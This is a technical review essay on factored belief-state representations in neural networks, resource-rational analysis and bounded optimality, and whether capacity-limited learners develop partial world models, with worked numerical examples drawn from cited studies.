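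The separation begins at the network's first step, which converts each token number into a vector. These vectors vary in about 12 dimensions, the number needed to give each factor's symbols their own space (two dimensions for each three-symbol factor and three for each four-symbol factor). The network also learned separate beliefs when Shai and colleagues arranged the factors in a chain, with the symbols of earlier factors setting the rules for later ones. Each token still determined all the symbols, so the condition for lossless factoring held.

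### When noise ties the factors together

Separate beliefs were enough for perfect prediction in these experiments, so Shai and colleagues added noise that made them insufficient. They replaced the correct token with a random one with probability ε, the noise level.

A smaller invented case shows why this correlates the factors. Two hidden coins are each equally likely to show heads or tails, and a message gives a result for each. Half the time the message is accurate, and half the time it is random. After the message "heads, heads", the probability of two heads is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8. Each coin has a 3/4 chance of being heads, so the separate beliefs multiply to only 9/16. They leave out the fact that if one coin is tails, the message must have been random, which makes heads less likely for the other coin.

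Shai and colleagues trained networks with noise levels from 0.1% to 50%. At every level, the activations fell to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, even though a factored representation now made predictions worse. The activations later expanded into more dimensions, especially at higher noise. Up to a noise level of 5%, the final result differed only slightly from the one without noise. Even at 50%, the variance was spread more like that of the separate beliefs than that of the joint ones.

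The paper interprets this as an inductive bias, a tendency of training to reach some kinds of solution before or instead of others. It argues that if networks simply went to the solution with the lowest loss, they would not need to pass through a factored one. But training proceeds in small steps, and the separate beliefs may just provide the largest early improvements. In the earlier example, the message provides 0.45 bits of information about the two coins, and the separate beliefs retain 0.38 of them. A learner that makes the largest improvements first would acquire those 0.38 bits before the remaining 0.07, even if it had no particular tendency to factor. A sharper test would use data in which the correlations provide more information than the separate beliefs, as with the two matching coins.

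### Agents that react to each other

Many real systems consist of parts that continually respond to one another, such as people in a conversation. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to this case. It models each agent as a machine with a hidden memory that receives symbols and produces symbols in response. If an observer sees all the symbols that pass between the agents, and the observer's beliefs about each agent's memory start out independent, they stay independent however strongly the agents influence each other.

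Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any pair of symbol sequences can be described as two agents in a feedback loop, so we learn little about a process from the fact that it can be described this way. The description saves dimensions only if the agents' memories are small.

In one experiment, two to five agents passed symbols around a ring, as in the game of telephone. Separate beliefs about N agents need at most 8N dimensions, while a joint belief can need up to 9^N − 1. For five agents, those limits are 40 and 59,048. With three or more agents, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variance in a trained transformer was within one of the number for exact separate beliefs. Joint beliefs would have needed 2.5 to 11 times as many.

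To check whether a network uses these beliefs, Ehrlich and colleagues replaced its belief about one agent in a two-agent system with the belief from a different history. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way from the ones for the original history to the ones implied by the new belief. This is good evidence that the network used its beliefs about each agent separately, although the intervention did not work well for every process they tried.

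They then hid one agent's symbols from the network. An observer who sees only the other agent's symbols has to infer what the hidden agent probably did, so each guess about one agent's memory now depends on a guess about the other's. In the process they used, the exact beliefs went from 8 dimensions to about 22. The networks' activations went from 16 dimensions to 27 on average, with an increase in all ten comparisons. Whether a learner can track the parts of the world separately therefore depends on what it can see, and an observer with less information may need a larger representation.

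### Is a capacity limit the cause?

Factoring saves dimensions, but a lack of width does not seem to be why networks do it. Shai and colleagues' main network had a width of 120, too narrow to give the joint beliefs their full 242 dimensions. When they raised the width to 480, which leaves ample room, the network still learned the factored form.

The results for recurrent networks are less clear. These networks read one token at a time and carry forward a memory of fixed size, so they can't look back at earlier tokens as a transformer does. In Shai and colleagues' tests, a simple recurrent network of width 32 needed 10 dimensions to account for 95% of the variance in its activations, and one of width 64 needed about 16. The LSTM, a more elaborate type, spread its activations over extra dimensions even at width 32. A simple recurrent network of width 256, which is wide enough to represent the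 full joint beliefs, was still much closer to the factored form. Width therefore affected these networks somewhat, but they didn't need a tight limit on it to factor.

When the factors are independent, separate beliefs about each one contain everything the joint belief does, so they are a compact form of the optimal structure. Experiments with independent factors therefore can't show what a network gives up when it is too small. Separate beliefs lose information only when the factors are correlated, as in the noise experiments. To measure the effect of a capacity limit, one would have to train networks of several widths at the same noise level and check whether the narrower ones represent fewer of the correlations.

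A shortage of training data could also favour factoring. There are about 10²¹ possible sequences of eight tokens, and half a million training steps with 25,000 sequences each cover about one in 100 billion of them. A network that learns a rule for each factor can apply it to combinations it has never seen. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) makes a related argument about image models. It proves, under its assumptions, that a model can handle new combinations of familiar properties, such as a known shape in a new position, only if the representations of those properties add together and lie at right angles. Networks might therefore factor because it helps them generalise, and any saving in width would be a side effect.

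The 95% measure has its own weakness, as the telephone game shows. Exact joint beliefs about five agents can vary in 59,048 dimensions, but 124 dimensions account for 95% of their variance, so the measure leaves out nearly all the dimensions of a joint belief even when they are all present. A network could store its separate beliefs in a few directions with high variance and some correlations in many directions with low variance, and the correlations would hardly change the count. Ehrlich and colleagues add that measures based on variance can't count features in superposition. The results show that the separate beliefs dominate the activations, but the networks may also store some of the correlations.

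The data were also unusually convenient, because every token revealed one symbol from each factor and most training sequences were only eight tokens long. Shai and colleagues did find similar results with 33 and 101 tokens. In their processes, the belief about a factor corresponds one to one with the probabilities of that factor's next symbol. Their experiments can therefore show that a network keeps the factors separate, but not whether it represents beliefs about hidden states or only predictions of the next symbols.

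### Evidence from language models

Nobody has specified the hidden structure of the text that large language models learn from, so researchers usually have to supply one. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models prompts of 20,000 symbols from simple sources with hidden states. They designed 30 of the 40 sources for the study, so those 30 were unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data.

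After enough symbols, a linear readout of the activations accounted for 83% to 99% of the variance in the correct belief states, depending on the model and the source. When Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief in the activations with a different one, the models' predictions shifted towards those the new belief implies. Inserting a random belief had no such effect. The smallest model often predicted poorly. For half of the 20 sources in two of the four families, it did no better than a predictor that uses only the last symbol.

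The study by Balcells and colleagues extends belief geometry from toy networks to much larger ones, but they chose sources that the models could predict well. They also acknowledge that the interventions might work by changing only the prediction of the next symbol. They left sources with several independent parts to future work, so the study doesn't test factoring.

Evidence from ordinary text is weaker. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), one language model wrote text while the experimenters steered it through eight hidden states, and a second model learned from that text. The second model's activations contained a noisier version of the beliefs that an optimal observer would hold. But a readout from them accounted for only about 8 percentage points more of the variance than one from a control model that had seen the eight states equally often. *Finding Belief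 Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features arranged as belief states would be, and found 13 candidates. Features can be arranged this way without representing a belief, and Levinson describes the evidence as preliminary.

The most direct test of factoring is *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026), which examines how existing models represent several variables that change independently in a text. The variables' contributions to the activations add together, as they would if the model tracked each variable separately. But their directions are not at right angles, and the same directions can carry information about more than one variable, so separate tracking does not prevent interference between variables in these models.

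## Resource-rational analysis: structure as the best use of limited means

Shai and colleagues' networks learned separate beliefs about each part of the world, which saves dimensions, even when they had dimensions to spare. Whether a structure is a good use of a learner's resources depends on which resources are scarce and what else the learner could have done with them. Bounded optimality, from computer science, and resource-rational analysis, from psychology, are closely related methods that make this comparison explicit.

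### The best program for a given machine

A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, but finding that action can take too long, as with exhaustive search in chess. The agent could first work out which calculations are worth doing, but this takes time too and is often harder than the original decision.

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid the problem by comparing programs instead of actions. Let V(l, M, E) be the average utility that a program l achieves when a machine M runs it in a set of environments E, including the effect of any delays. An agent is bounded optimal if its program has the highest V of any program M can run. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has about 67 million bits, so it can hold any one of about 2^67,000,000 programs. At least one of them gets the best average result in tournament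 chess, though nobody knows which. Bounded optimality is therefore always achievable, unlike perfect rationality. It is the constrained optimum for a whole machine, given its limits on both memory and computing time.

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads the address on each letter and has to choose a bin before the next letter arrives. Suppose a quick procedure reads 60% of addresses correctly and takes 2 seconds, while a slow one reads 90% correctly and takes 5 seconds. The best program runs only the slow procedure if the next letter always arrives after 6 seconds, and only the quick one if it always arrives after 4 seconds.

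Now suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 10 seconds. The slow procedure alone then succeeds 45% of the time and the quick one 48%. A program that runs the quick procedure first and then the slow one, and uses the best answer it has when time runs out, succeeds 57% of the time. An agent with unlimited time would never need the quick procedure, so the constrained optimum again contains something that the ideal structure does not.

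In a simulation with 40 candidate networks, Russell and Subramanian found that the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware, at the arrival rate that suited both. They assumed a formula for how accuracy improves with running time, so a real sorter might gain more or less.

### From machines to minds

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply similar reasoning to human thought, and Lieder (2020) names bounded optimality as the source of the mathematical definition. A researcher first specifies the task, the mental operations available and what each one costs. The next step is to derive the procedure with the highest value of

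expected utility of the result − expected cost of the resources used.

The researcher then compares this procedure with what people do and revises the assumptions about operations and costs if the two don't match.

For example, suppose a person has to tell whether a coin lands heads 60% or 40% of the time, as in Hellman and Cover's problem. A correct answer scores 1, and each toss watched takes 0.02 off the score for time and effort. The person decides beforehand how many tosses to watch. One toss gives the correct answer 60% of the time, three tosses 64.8% and five tosses 68.3%. After the deduction, the average scores are 0.580, 0.588 and 0.583, and longer series score lower. It is therefore best to watch three tosses, even though five would give a more reliable answer.

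This person is careless if judged by accuracy alone. *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (2020) describes how the method reinterprets many cognitive biases in this way, as the best available compromise between the harm an error does and the effort of avoiding it.

### A price for every bit

Some versions of the method charge for information instead of time. Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, describe an agent that chooses an action A on the basis of its beliefs about the world W. The agent maximises

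E[U(W, A)] − λ · I(W; A),

where U is utility, λ is the price of one bit, and I(W; A) is the number of bits that the action carries about the world. An agent that always takes the same action pays nothing, because its action doesn't depend on which world it is in. The solution is the exponential choice rule,

P(a | w) = P(a) · 2^(U(w, a)/λ) / Z(w),

where P(a) is how often the agent takes action a overall, and Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rule has the same form as the one for lossy compression of the past, with utility in place of prediction error. A low price makes the agent choose the best action almost every time. A high price makes it rely more on the actions it usually takes.

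Suppose an agent has to dress for rain or sun, which are equally likely. An umbrella is worth 1 in rain and 0 in sun, a sun hat is worth 1 in sun and 0 in rain, and a light jacket is worth 0.7 in both.

If the agent never takes the jacket, it takes the umbrella and the hat equally often, and the rule gives it a 2^(1/λ)/(1 + 2^(1/λ)) chance of matching the weather. This policy is best as long as its score minus the information penalty is above 0.7, because always taking the jacket scores 0.7 and requires no information.

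| Price per bit | Best policy | Bits used | Expected utility | Score after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Match the weather | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.900 |
| 0.20 | Match the weather | 0.80 | 0.970 | 0.809 |
| 0.30 | Match the weather | 0.56 | 0.910 | 0.741 |
| 0.38 | Match the weather | 0.42 | 0.861 | 0.702 |
| 0.39 | Always take the jacket | 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

The two policies are equally good when the penalty on information is about 0.385. Just below that value, the agent uses 0.41 bits and matches the weather 86% of the time, while just above it, the agent takes the jacket whatever the weather. If the jacket were not an option, the agent would use fewer bits as the penalty rose but would always track the weather to some extent.

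The size of the jump depends on how good the safe action is. If the jacket is worth 0.6, the agent tracks the weather until the penalty reaches 0.84 per bit, and by then it is using only 0.11 bits. If the jacket is worth 0.9, the agent stops at a penalty of 0.10 per bit, while it is still using 0.99 bits.

### Prices and limits have different effects

The jump happens because each bit the agent uses carries a penalty. If there were no penalty but the agent could use at most 0.2 bits per decision on average, its best policy would be to track the weather about half the time, using 0.41 bits each time, and take the jacket otherwise. This policy earns 0.777. As the limit falls to zero, the agent tracks the weather less and less often, with no sudden change.

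A limit can still remove a whole distinction if many distinctions share it. Suppose an agent makes a hundred separate decisions like this one, with different amounts at stake, and has 80 bits for all of them. A bit used for one decision is unavailable for the others, so a decision should get a bit only if the bit is worth at least as much there as elsewhere. When the total shrinks, the agent first drops the distinction with the lowest stakes. Losing 0.41 bits, about half of 1% of the total, can be enough to remove that distinction completely while leaving the other 99 unchanged. Scherlis and colleagues' rule for dividing a layer's dimensions among features has a similar threshold.

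Arumugam, Ho and colleagues simulated an agent with three actions and uncertain beliefs about their rewards, which averaged −1, 0 and 1. As the penalty on using information rose, the agent stopped taking the worst action and then the middle one, leaving only the best. At very high penalties, it chose almost at random. This can't be the exact optimum, because always taking the action with the highest average reward also uses no information and earns more. A very high penalty should therefore lead to a fixed habit. The algorithm starts from random choice and probably hadn't run for long enough to reach that habit.

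Turner, Arumugam and colleagues, in *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, studied how the effect of a capacity limit depends on the task. Their agent starts at the centre of a 3 × 3 grid and has to reach a reward that appears in one of two cells. For each limit on bits, they calculated the policy closest to the optimal one. If the two cells are at opposite edges, one bit is almost enough, because the agent only has to choose between up and down. Below one bit, its performance falls steeply. If the cells are adjacent corners, perfect play takes more bits, but an agent with very few bits does better than it would with opposite edges, because the two routes share some moves.

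When one reward was easier to reach, agents with few bits specialised in it, especially if it was also the more common one. When the two rewards were equally easy to reach and equally common, the agents moved towards each with equal probability. These results come from calculated policies, so they describe what a limited agent should do and not what a network would learn.

### What people leave out of a maze

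*People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people simplify problems in a resource-rational way. Participants moved a dot to a goal in mazes on an 11 × 11 grid. Each maze had a cross-shaped wall in the centre, and those in the main set had seven obstacles whose positions varied.

The researchers' model, value-guided construal, chooses which obstacles to include in a simplified maze. It gives each simplified maze a score equal to

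utility of the resulting plan in the real maze − number of obstacles included.

Each step to the goal lowers the score by 1, as does each obstacle the planner includes in its simplified maze. Suppose an obstacle blocks a route of six steps and another route takes eight. A planner that leaves out the obstacle will choose the short route and get stuck. A planner that includes it will take the longer route and score −8 − 1 = −9. Including an obstacle that affects no good route lowers the score without improving the plan. The best simplified maze therefore includes only the obstacles that change the plan, whether they are nearby or distant. Like a value-equivalent model, it can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect the decision.

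In the first experiment, 161 people completed twelve mazes and rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that the model included. On a scale from 0 to 1, reported awareness was 0.13 higher for each standard deviation increase in the model's prediction. A second experiment, with 162 people, gave similar results even though the obstacles disappeared after the first move, which forced participants to plan in advance.

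A third experiment, with 156 people, used mazes in which some important obstacles were far from the best route. Half of the participants saw two possible positions for an obstacle and had to say which was correct. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.9 times higher for each standard deviation increase in the model's prediction. In the last two experiments, with 167 and 179 people, participants had to move the mouse over an obstacle to see it. They tended to uncover the obstacles the model included and to look at them for longer.

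People might remember these obstacles just from looking at them or moving past them. To test this, Ho and colleagues showed the same mazes to new participants, for the same length of time, as patterns in an unrelated task. Another group followed a trail along an earlier participant's path, so they made the same moves without planning. After the researchers accounted for what these two groups remembered, the model still helped predict what the planners remembered.

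They also compared the model with ten other predictors, such as an obstacle's distance from the goal and how often a standard search algorithm ran into it. In the last three experiments, the model contributed more to the predictions than any other predictor. In the first two, the distance between the obstacle and the route contributed more. So usefulness for planning explains much of what people remembered, but nearness also had a large effect.

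### Can the method explain any behaviour?

A critic could object that a researcher who can choose the costs freely can make almost any behaviour look optimal. In the coin task, watching one toss is best at any cost between 0.024 and 0.1 per toss, watching three is best between about 0.017 and 0.024, and longer series are best at lower costs. Finding a cost that fits a person's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the person is resource-rational.

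The theory can still be tested. It rules out watching an even number of tosses, for example, because a second or fourth toss can't make the answer more reliable. More importantly, researchers can use a cost estimated in one situation to predict behavior in others. If a person watches three tosses for a prize of 1, the range of costs consistent with that choice implies that they should watch between 7 and 13 for a prize of 2. If they still watch three, the researcher has to give up either the estimated cost or the claim that the person is resource-rational. The method allows such revisions, so a revised account needs a new test.

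Researchers can also independently measure the benefit of thinking. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* uses a chess engine to estimate how much further thought would improve a move. It reports that players spend longer on moves when thinking is more useful, and that they take into account the time it uses up. Ho and colleagues registered their main predictions in advance, with a fixed penalty of 1 per obstacle, which limited their freedom to adjust them later.

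Lieder and Griffiths make the more general point in the abstract of *Resource-rational analysis* that infinitely many mechanisms can generate any given observation. A theory that assumes only limited resources, or only rationality, therefore leaves too many candidate mechanisms, and combining the two assumptions reduces the number.

### The cost of finding a good simplification

Another objection is that finding the best simplification may take more work than it saves. A maze with seven obstacles can be simplified in 128 ways. Ho and colleagues calculated a plan for each one and tested it in the full maze. A person who did this would do far more work than one who included every obstacle and planned once. Ho and colleagues say their calculation is a standard for judging behaviour, not a description of how people think.

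*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that finding resource-rational designs is intractable for evolution too, meaning no known procedure can do it in a reasonable time in all cases.

However, a long search can be worthwhile if the agent uses the resulting program many times. In some cases the search is also manageable; Russell and Subramanian's algorithm can find the best sequence of 40 mail-sorting procedures without checking the roughly one trillion candidates. They also prove that small errors in learning the procedures cause only a limited loss in performance. Suppose each learned procedure is within 0.02 of the best one with the same running time, and the estimates of how well the procedures work are off by at most 0.01. The resulting program then falls short of the bounded-optimal one by at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04.

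*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that takes little computation and needs no search over simplifications. The planner starts with a nearly empty maze and plans a route. It then follows the route in simulation, checking the real maze one step ahead. If an obstacle is in the way, the planner adds it to the simplified maze and replans. It also gradually drops obstacles it no longer needs.

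Chen and colleagues reanalysed Ho and colleagues' data and found that this method predicted people's behaviour better than value-guided construal did. In the test of recall for obstacles' positions, its correlation with the data was 0.95, against 0.93. The difference was larger when predicting which obstacles people uncovered with the mouse, with correlations of 0.88 against 0.65 on one set of mazes and 0.95 against 0.74 on the other.

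The two models usually agree about which obstacles matter, so Chen and colleagues designed another experiment to distinguish them. Participants saw a ball above a set of obstacles and predicted which of five sections of the floor it would land in. The ball would hit some obstacles that didn't change which section it landed in. Value-guided construal leaves these out because they don't affect the answer, but the just-in-time method includes them because the simulated ball runs into them. Other obstacles could change the answer, but the ball would hit them only about half the time. People remembered the obstacles that didn't affect the answer better. Across the obstacles tested, the correlation between the model's predictions and people's memory was 0.84 for the just-in-time method and −0.65 for value-guided construal.

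People in this experiment therefore kept the details that their way of thinking brought up, even when those details were useless for the answer. Someone looking only at the result might mistake a useless obstacle for something the task required.

The method that uses fewer resources also has limits. It works when objects matter only at close range and the scene stays visible, so the planner can look up details when needed. In simulated mazes, it gave the best balance of plan length, computation and memory under most of the penalties Chen and colleagues tried. But when computation was penalized heavily and memory lightly, the best policy was to include every obstacle rather than simplify.

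### Whether a trained network pays for its bits

The most important objection for neural networks is that processing more information need not use more resources. *Rational inattention in mice* starts from the premise that all organisms have a limited metabolic budget, which restricts how much information they can process. A standard network, however, performs the same number of operations whether its activations carry one bit about the weather or ten. If it has spare capacity, it can keep a distinction without using more resources, so saving resources gives it no reason to switch to the jacket.

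A network with no spare capacity, by contrast, has to give up one distinction to keep another, like the agent with a hundred decisions. How much it gives up is hard to know in advance, because that depends on everything else the network has to represent. The tradeoff also isn't necessarily in bits, because a narrow layer limits the number of dimensions, and with superposition a feature's share of those dimensions doesn't translate directly into bits.

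Training can also explicitly penalise the use of information. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) connects this kind of penalty to a common form of reinforcement learning that penalises a policy for departing from a reference policy. The penalty is the relative entropy between the two. If the reference is the agent's own average behaviour, the average penalty equals the number of bits that its actions carry about the world.

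Suppose instead that the reference stays fixed and gives the umbrella, the hat and the jacket equal probability. As the penalty weight rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the agent's chance of choosing the best item for the weather falls only from 63% to 52%, and its choice never stops depending on the weather. The sudden change at 0.385 disappears because the agent can no longer make the jacket a default that incurs no penalty. So even when training does impose a penalty, its exact form determines whether a distinction disappears suddenly or weakens gradually.

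According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), some proposals for AI alignment use resource rationality to account for the limited cognitive abilities of the humans an AI system is meant to serve. Used this way, the theory describes people rather than the structure of networks.

*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) is closer to the question of what limited networks do. It relates reasoning in language models to resource-rational analysis, in which a system has to decide which computations to perform and when to stop. The penalty for computation is easier to specify here. If training subtracts a small amount from the reward for every token a model writes while reasoning, a researcher can calculate how long the model should reason on problems where more reasoning helps by a known amount. But that penalty applies to computing time and does not directly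 penalize what the model represents in its activations at each step, so a model that writes less may still represent the problem in just as much detail.

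## Are limited learners pushed toward partial world models?

An optimal regulator that faces enough different tasks has to contain a model of its world. A network too small for the whole model might learn part of it. A partial world model would be an internal structure that gives right answers to some questions about how the world behaves, across many tasks, and wrong answers to others. But a collection of habits also gives some right and some wrong answers, so we first need a test that distinguishes the two.

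### Telling a model from a set of habits

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a program can score almost perfectly on a test of single moves without having any information about the board. In their version of Connect-4, two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column still has room. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

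Two proposed tests look further ahead. The compression test takes two sequences of moves that lead to the same position and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two different positions and checks whether the model picks out the continuations that are legal in one but not the other. The random program treats all positions alike, so it passes the first test and fails the second completely.

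Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, add a test that uses questions the original training could not have prepared the network for. They give each state of the world an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network (train it a little further) on a few labelled examples. They then check how it labels other inputs, and repeat this with many different labellings. If the network relies on the states, it should give the same label to two inputs that lead to the same state, and often give different labels to inputs that lead to different states. A network with a partial world model should pass for at least some distinctions between states, because the same internal structure has to serve questions it was not fitted to.

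The two-state learner for the a/b source is an example of a partial pass. It would always give the same label to baa and abaa, which share a predictive state, but it could never give different labels to baa and baaa. Its only mistakes come from merging states. The opposite mistake is splitting a state, such as treating the same position differently depending on the order of the moves that led to it. Splitting usually uses capacity instead of saving it, so a capacity limit explains merging much more easily than splitting. One exception is the three-state coin counter, which gave opposite answers after HHHTT and TTHHH.

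The argument that limited learners end up with partial world models rests on three premises, and a fourth is needed to apply it to a particular network:

1. The learner is too small for the ideal structure.
2. Training brings it close to the constrained optimum.
3. The constrained optimum is a partial world model and not a set of habits.
4. We can predict which parts of the world the model keeps.

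### Is the world always bigger than the learner?

The big world hypothesis is the view that an agent's world exceeds its capacity. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, derive a version of it from the fact that an agent is part of its environment. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can simulate any computer, so a pattern of cells could in principle be an agent, with some cells for its inputs, some for its outputs and some for its memory. A memory of 1,000 cells has 2^1,000 possible settings, while the grid around it has infinitely many cells. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the agent's capacity can't exceed the size of its memory, so even a larger agent, with its higher limit, has behaviours it can't produce.

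They conclude that the best use of limited capacity is to keep adapting. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time for a long stretch, then 10% of the time for another, and keeps alternating. If a predictor stores one fixed probability, its best choice is 1/2, which gives an average surprise of 1 bit per toss. If it relearns the probability after every switch, its average surprise approaches 0.47 bits. Its model is then partial in time, because it covers only the current stretch.

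The theorem behind this conclusion applies only to agents that maximise "interactivity", which is how many bits shorter the shortest program that produces an agent's future behaviour becomes when the program is given the agent's past behaviour. Lewandowski and colleagues estimate this by comparing the prediction errors of a frozen copy of the agent with those of a copy that keeps learning. An agent that stops learning is suboptimal by this measure only because the two copies are then identical, which makes the score zero. An agent with some other goal may have no reason to keep learning.

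A more basic reply is that a task may require modeling very little of the world. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a hidden coin. At each step, an agent either tosses the coin again or leaves it alone, and a sensor then reports which side is up, with some chance of error. An agent that left the coin alone could collect readings forever. Like the ideal observer of Hellman and Cover's coins, it would have to track d, here the number of "heads" readings minus "tails" readings, which has no limit. A model that covers every possible course of action therefore needs infinitely many states.

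Now suppose the agent follows a fixed routine. It tosses the coin, leaves it alone once or twice, and tosses it again. It never gets more than three readings of the same toss, so d stays between −3 and 3 and only seven beliefs can occur. A small machine can hold an exact model of everything that will happen to this agent. Baltieri and colleagues distinguish such a model of the actual interaction from a model of the environment, which also covers actions the agent never takes. The same machine has only a partial model of the environment, because it can't represent what ten readings in a row would imply.

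There is more direct evidence that size limits language models. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models of several sizes on web text and fitted a curve to their prediction errors. The part of the error that depends on size was proportional to 1/M^0.283, where M is the size of the model, so doubling the size removes about 18% of it. If the smaller models had already learned everything useful, extra parameters would not have helped. Larger models may also learn faster from the same text, but this is unlikely to explain all of the gain. The premise that the learner is too small therefore looks sound for models of general text, but it has to be checked case by case for networks with narrow tasks.

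### Does training find the best solution that fits?

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred images. It showed them 15 at a time, they selected the ones they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm produced variations of those. Each image was the output of a small network that took a pixel's position and returned its colour, so the image showed everything the network could do. One of the best-known images is a skull.

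In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to draw the same skull. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which reduces the error in small steps. The two networks had the same architecture and produced practically identical images, but they worked very differently. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, so the same weights draw both halves of the skull. Changing a single weight can open the mouth while the rest of the face stays intact. In the trained network, the twelve layers before the output contain irregular patterns, and symmetry appears only in the final image. Changing one of its weights distorts the skull in meaningless ways.

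Kumar and colleagues call the bred network's structure unified and factored, because it computes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They call the trained network's structure fractured and entangled. They still found this disorder when they examined directions that don't line up with single neurons, which counts against the objection that the trained network's features are just as orderly but lie along such directions.

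The two skulls have the same error, so if error is the only standard, both are optimal for a network of this size. The comparison therefore shows that many different structures can share the optimum and that something other than error decides between them. It doesn't show that training missed the optimum. *Learning the identity* (2026) analyses a much simpler case, a network with two linear layers whose output should equal its input. The first layer can rotate the input and the second can rotate it back, or both can leave it unchanged. The random noise in SGD favoured layers close to pure rotations or reflections. Adding weight decay, the penalty on large weights, brought both layers close to leaving the input unchanged. A penalty can therefore lead training to the simpler solution, even when the capacity limit allows many others.

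A tight size limit may not force a network to learn the unified solution, even though drawing two halves separately ought to take more weights than drawing one and mirroring it. Kumar and colleagues also tried SGD on the original wiring of the Picbreeder networks, which is much sparser and in which a perfect solution is known to exist, but it failed to reproduce the images. It succeeded only after they converted the wiring into regular, fully connected layers, and the extra weights that made the task learnable also made the fractured solution possible.

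Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, tested the effect of a tighter limit more directly. They cut a network trained to produce an image of a skull from 5,477 weights to 343, retraining it as they went. To measure its structure, they changed each remaining weight slightly, one at a time, and used a vision-language model to judge whether the image still showed a skull. The score is the share of weights for which it did. Networks pruned by removing neurons that nearly duplicated others in the same layer scored above zero, though as low as 5% with the weakest training method. Networks pruned to the same number of weights by three standard methods scored zero. Under the same pruning rule, the score also peaked at a particular depth for each image and fell quickly in shallower and deeper networks.

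A weakness of this score is that it rewards robustness. A network with no spare weights might fail under small perturbations even if it used one mechanism for both halves of the skull. Still, the pruned networks were equally small, so the number of weights can't explain the difference between them. Do and colleagues also found that optimisers that reached a lower error produced higher scores, which suggests that ordinary training stops short of the best solution. The network without memory in ForkWorld also did much worse than its capacity limit allowed.

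Whether the fracture matters depends on what the network has to do next. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) uses the function |x| as an example. A network can compute it as k · [ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)] with k = 1, so that one weight sets the slope on both sides of zero. If further training on only positive inputs raises k to 1.1, the network's answer for −2 also changes, from 2 to 2.2. Networks that learn |x| from scratch usually have no single weight that controls both sides.

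Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained networks toward a variation of a function and back again, using only some of the inputs, then tested them on the rest. Networks with a unified structure forgot much less on the inputs left out of training. They had built the unified networks for |x| by hand, so something else about them might have explained the difference. But forgetting also fell in new networks trained to imitate the internal structure of unified ones, so structure is the likely cause. However, if the new slope was too far from the old one, training broke the unified structure too.

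Evidence from language models is thinner. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. It may have a single procedure for counting, or separate procedures that now cover more cases. Either way, the weaker model was more visibly fractured, whereas we would expect smaller models to be more unified if the argument from capacity held.

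Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their networks each learned a single image and that more data, other architectures or suitable penalties might produce unified structures. They attribute the difference to the order of learning. Picbreeder's users found symmetry long before they found a skull, and everything they bred later inherited that symmetry, whereas SGD was used to fit the skull from the start. If they are right, the history of training can matter more than the size of the network, and we can't infer a network's structure from its capacity limit even when its error is as low as that limit allows.

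### Is the best limited solution a model?

If training did find the constrained optimum, the main reason to expect a world model there is that world models are compact. The street map of Manhattan that Vafa and colleagues used has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each segment needs at most 29 bits: 13 for the intersection where it starts, 13 for the one where it ends and 3 for its compass direction. The whole map therefore takes less than 290,000 bits. A navigator without a map could memorise the best next turn for every pair of current intersection and destination, but there are about 21 million pairs, which take 63 million bits at 3 bits each. A learner with a million bits of storage could fit the map but not the memorised turns.

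Computing time can also be limited. The navigator with the map has to search for a route, while the one with the table looks up each turn in a single step. Scarce computing time therefore favours the table, even though the map needs fewer parameters. A learner short of both parameters and computing time may do best with a mixture, such as a rough map plus memorised turns for the busiest routes.

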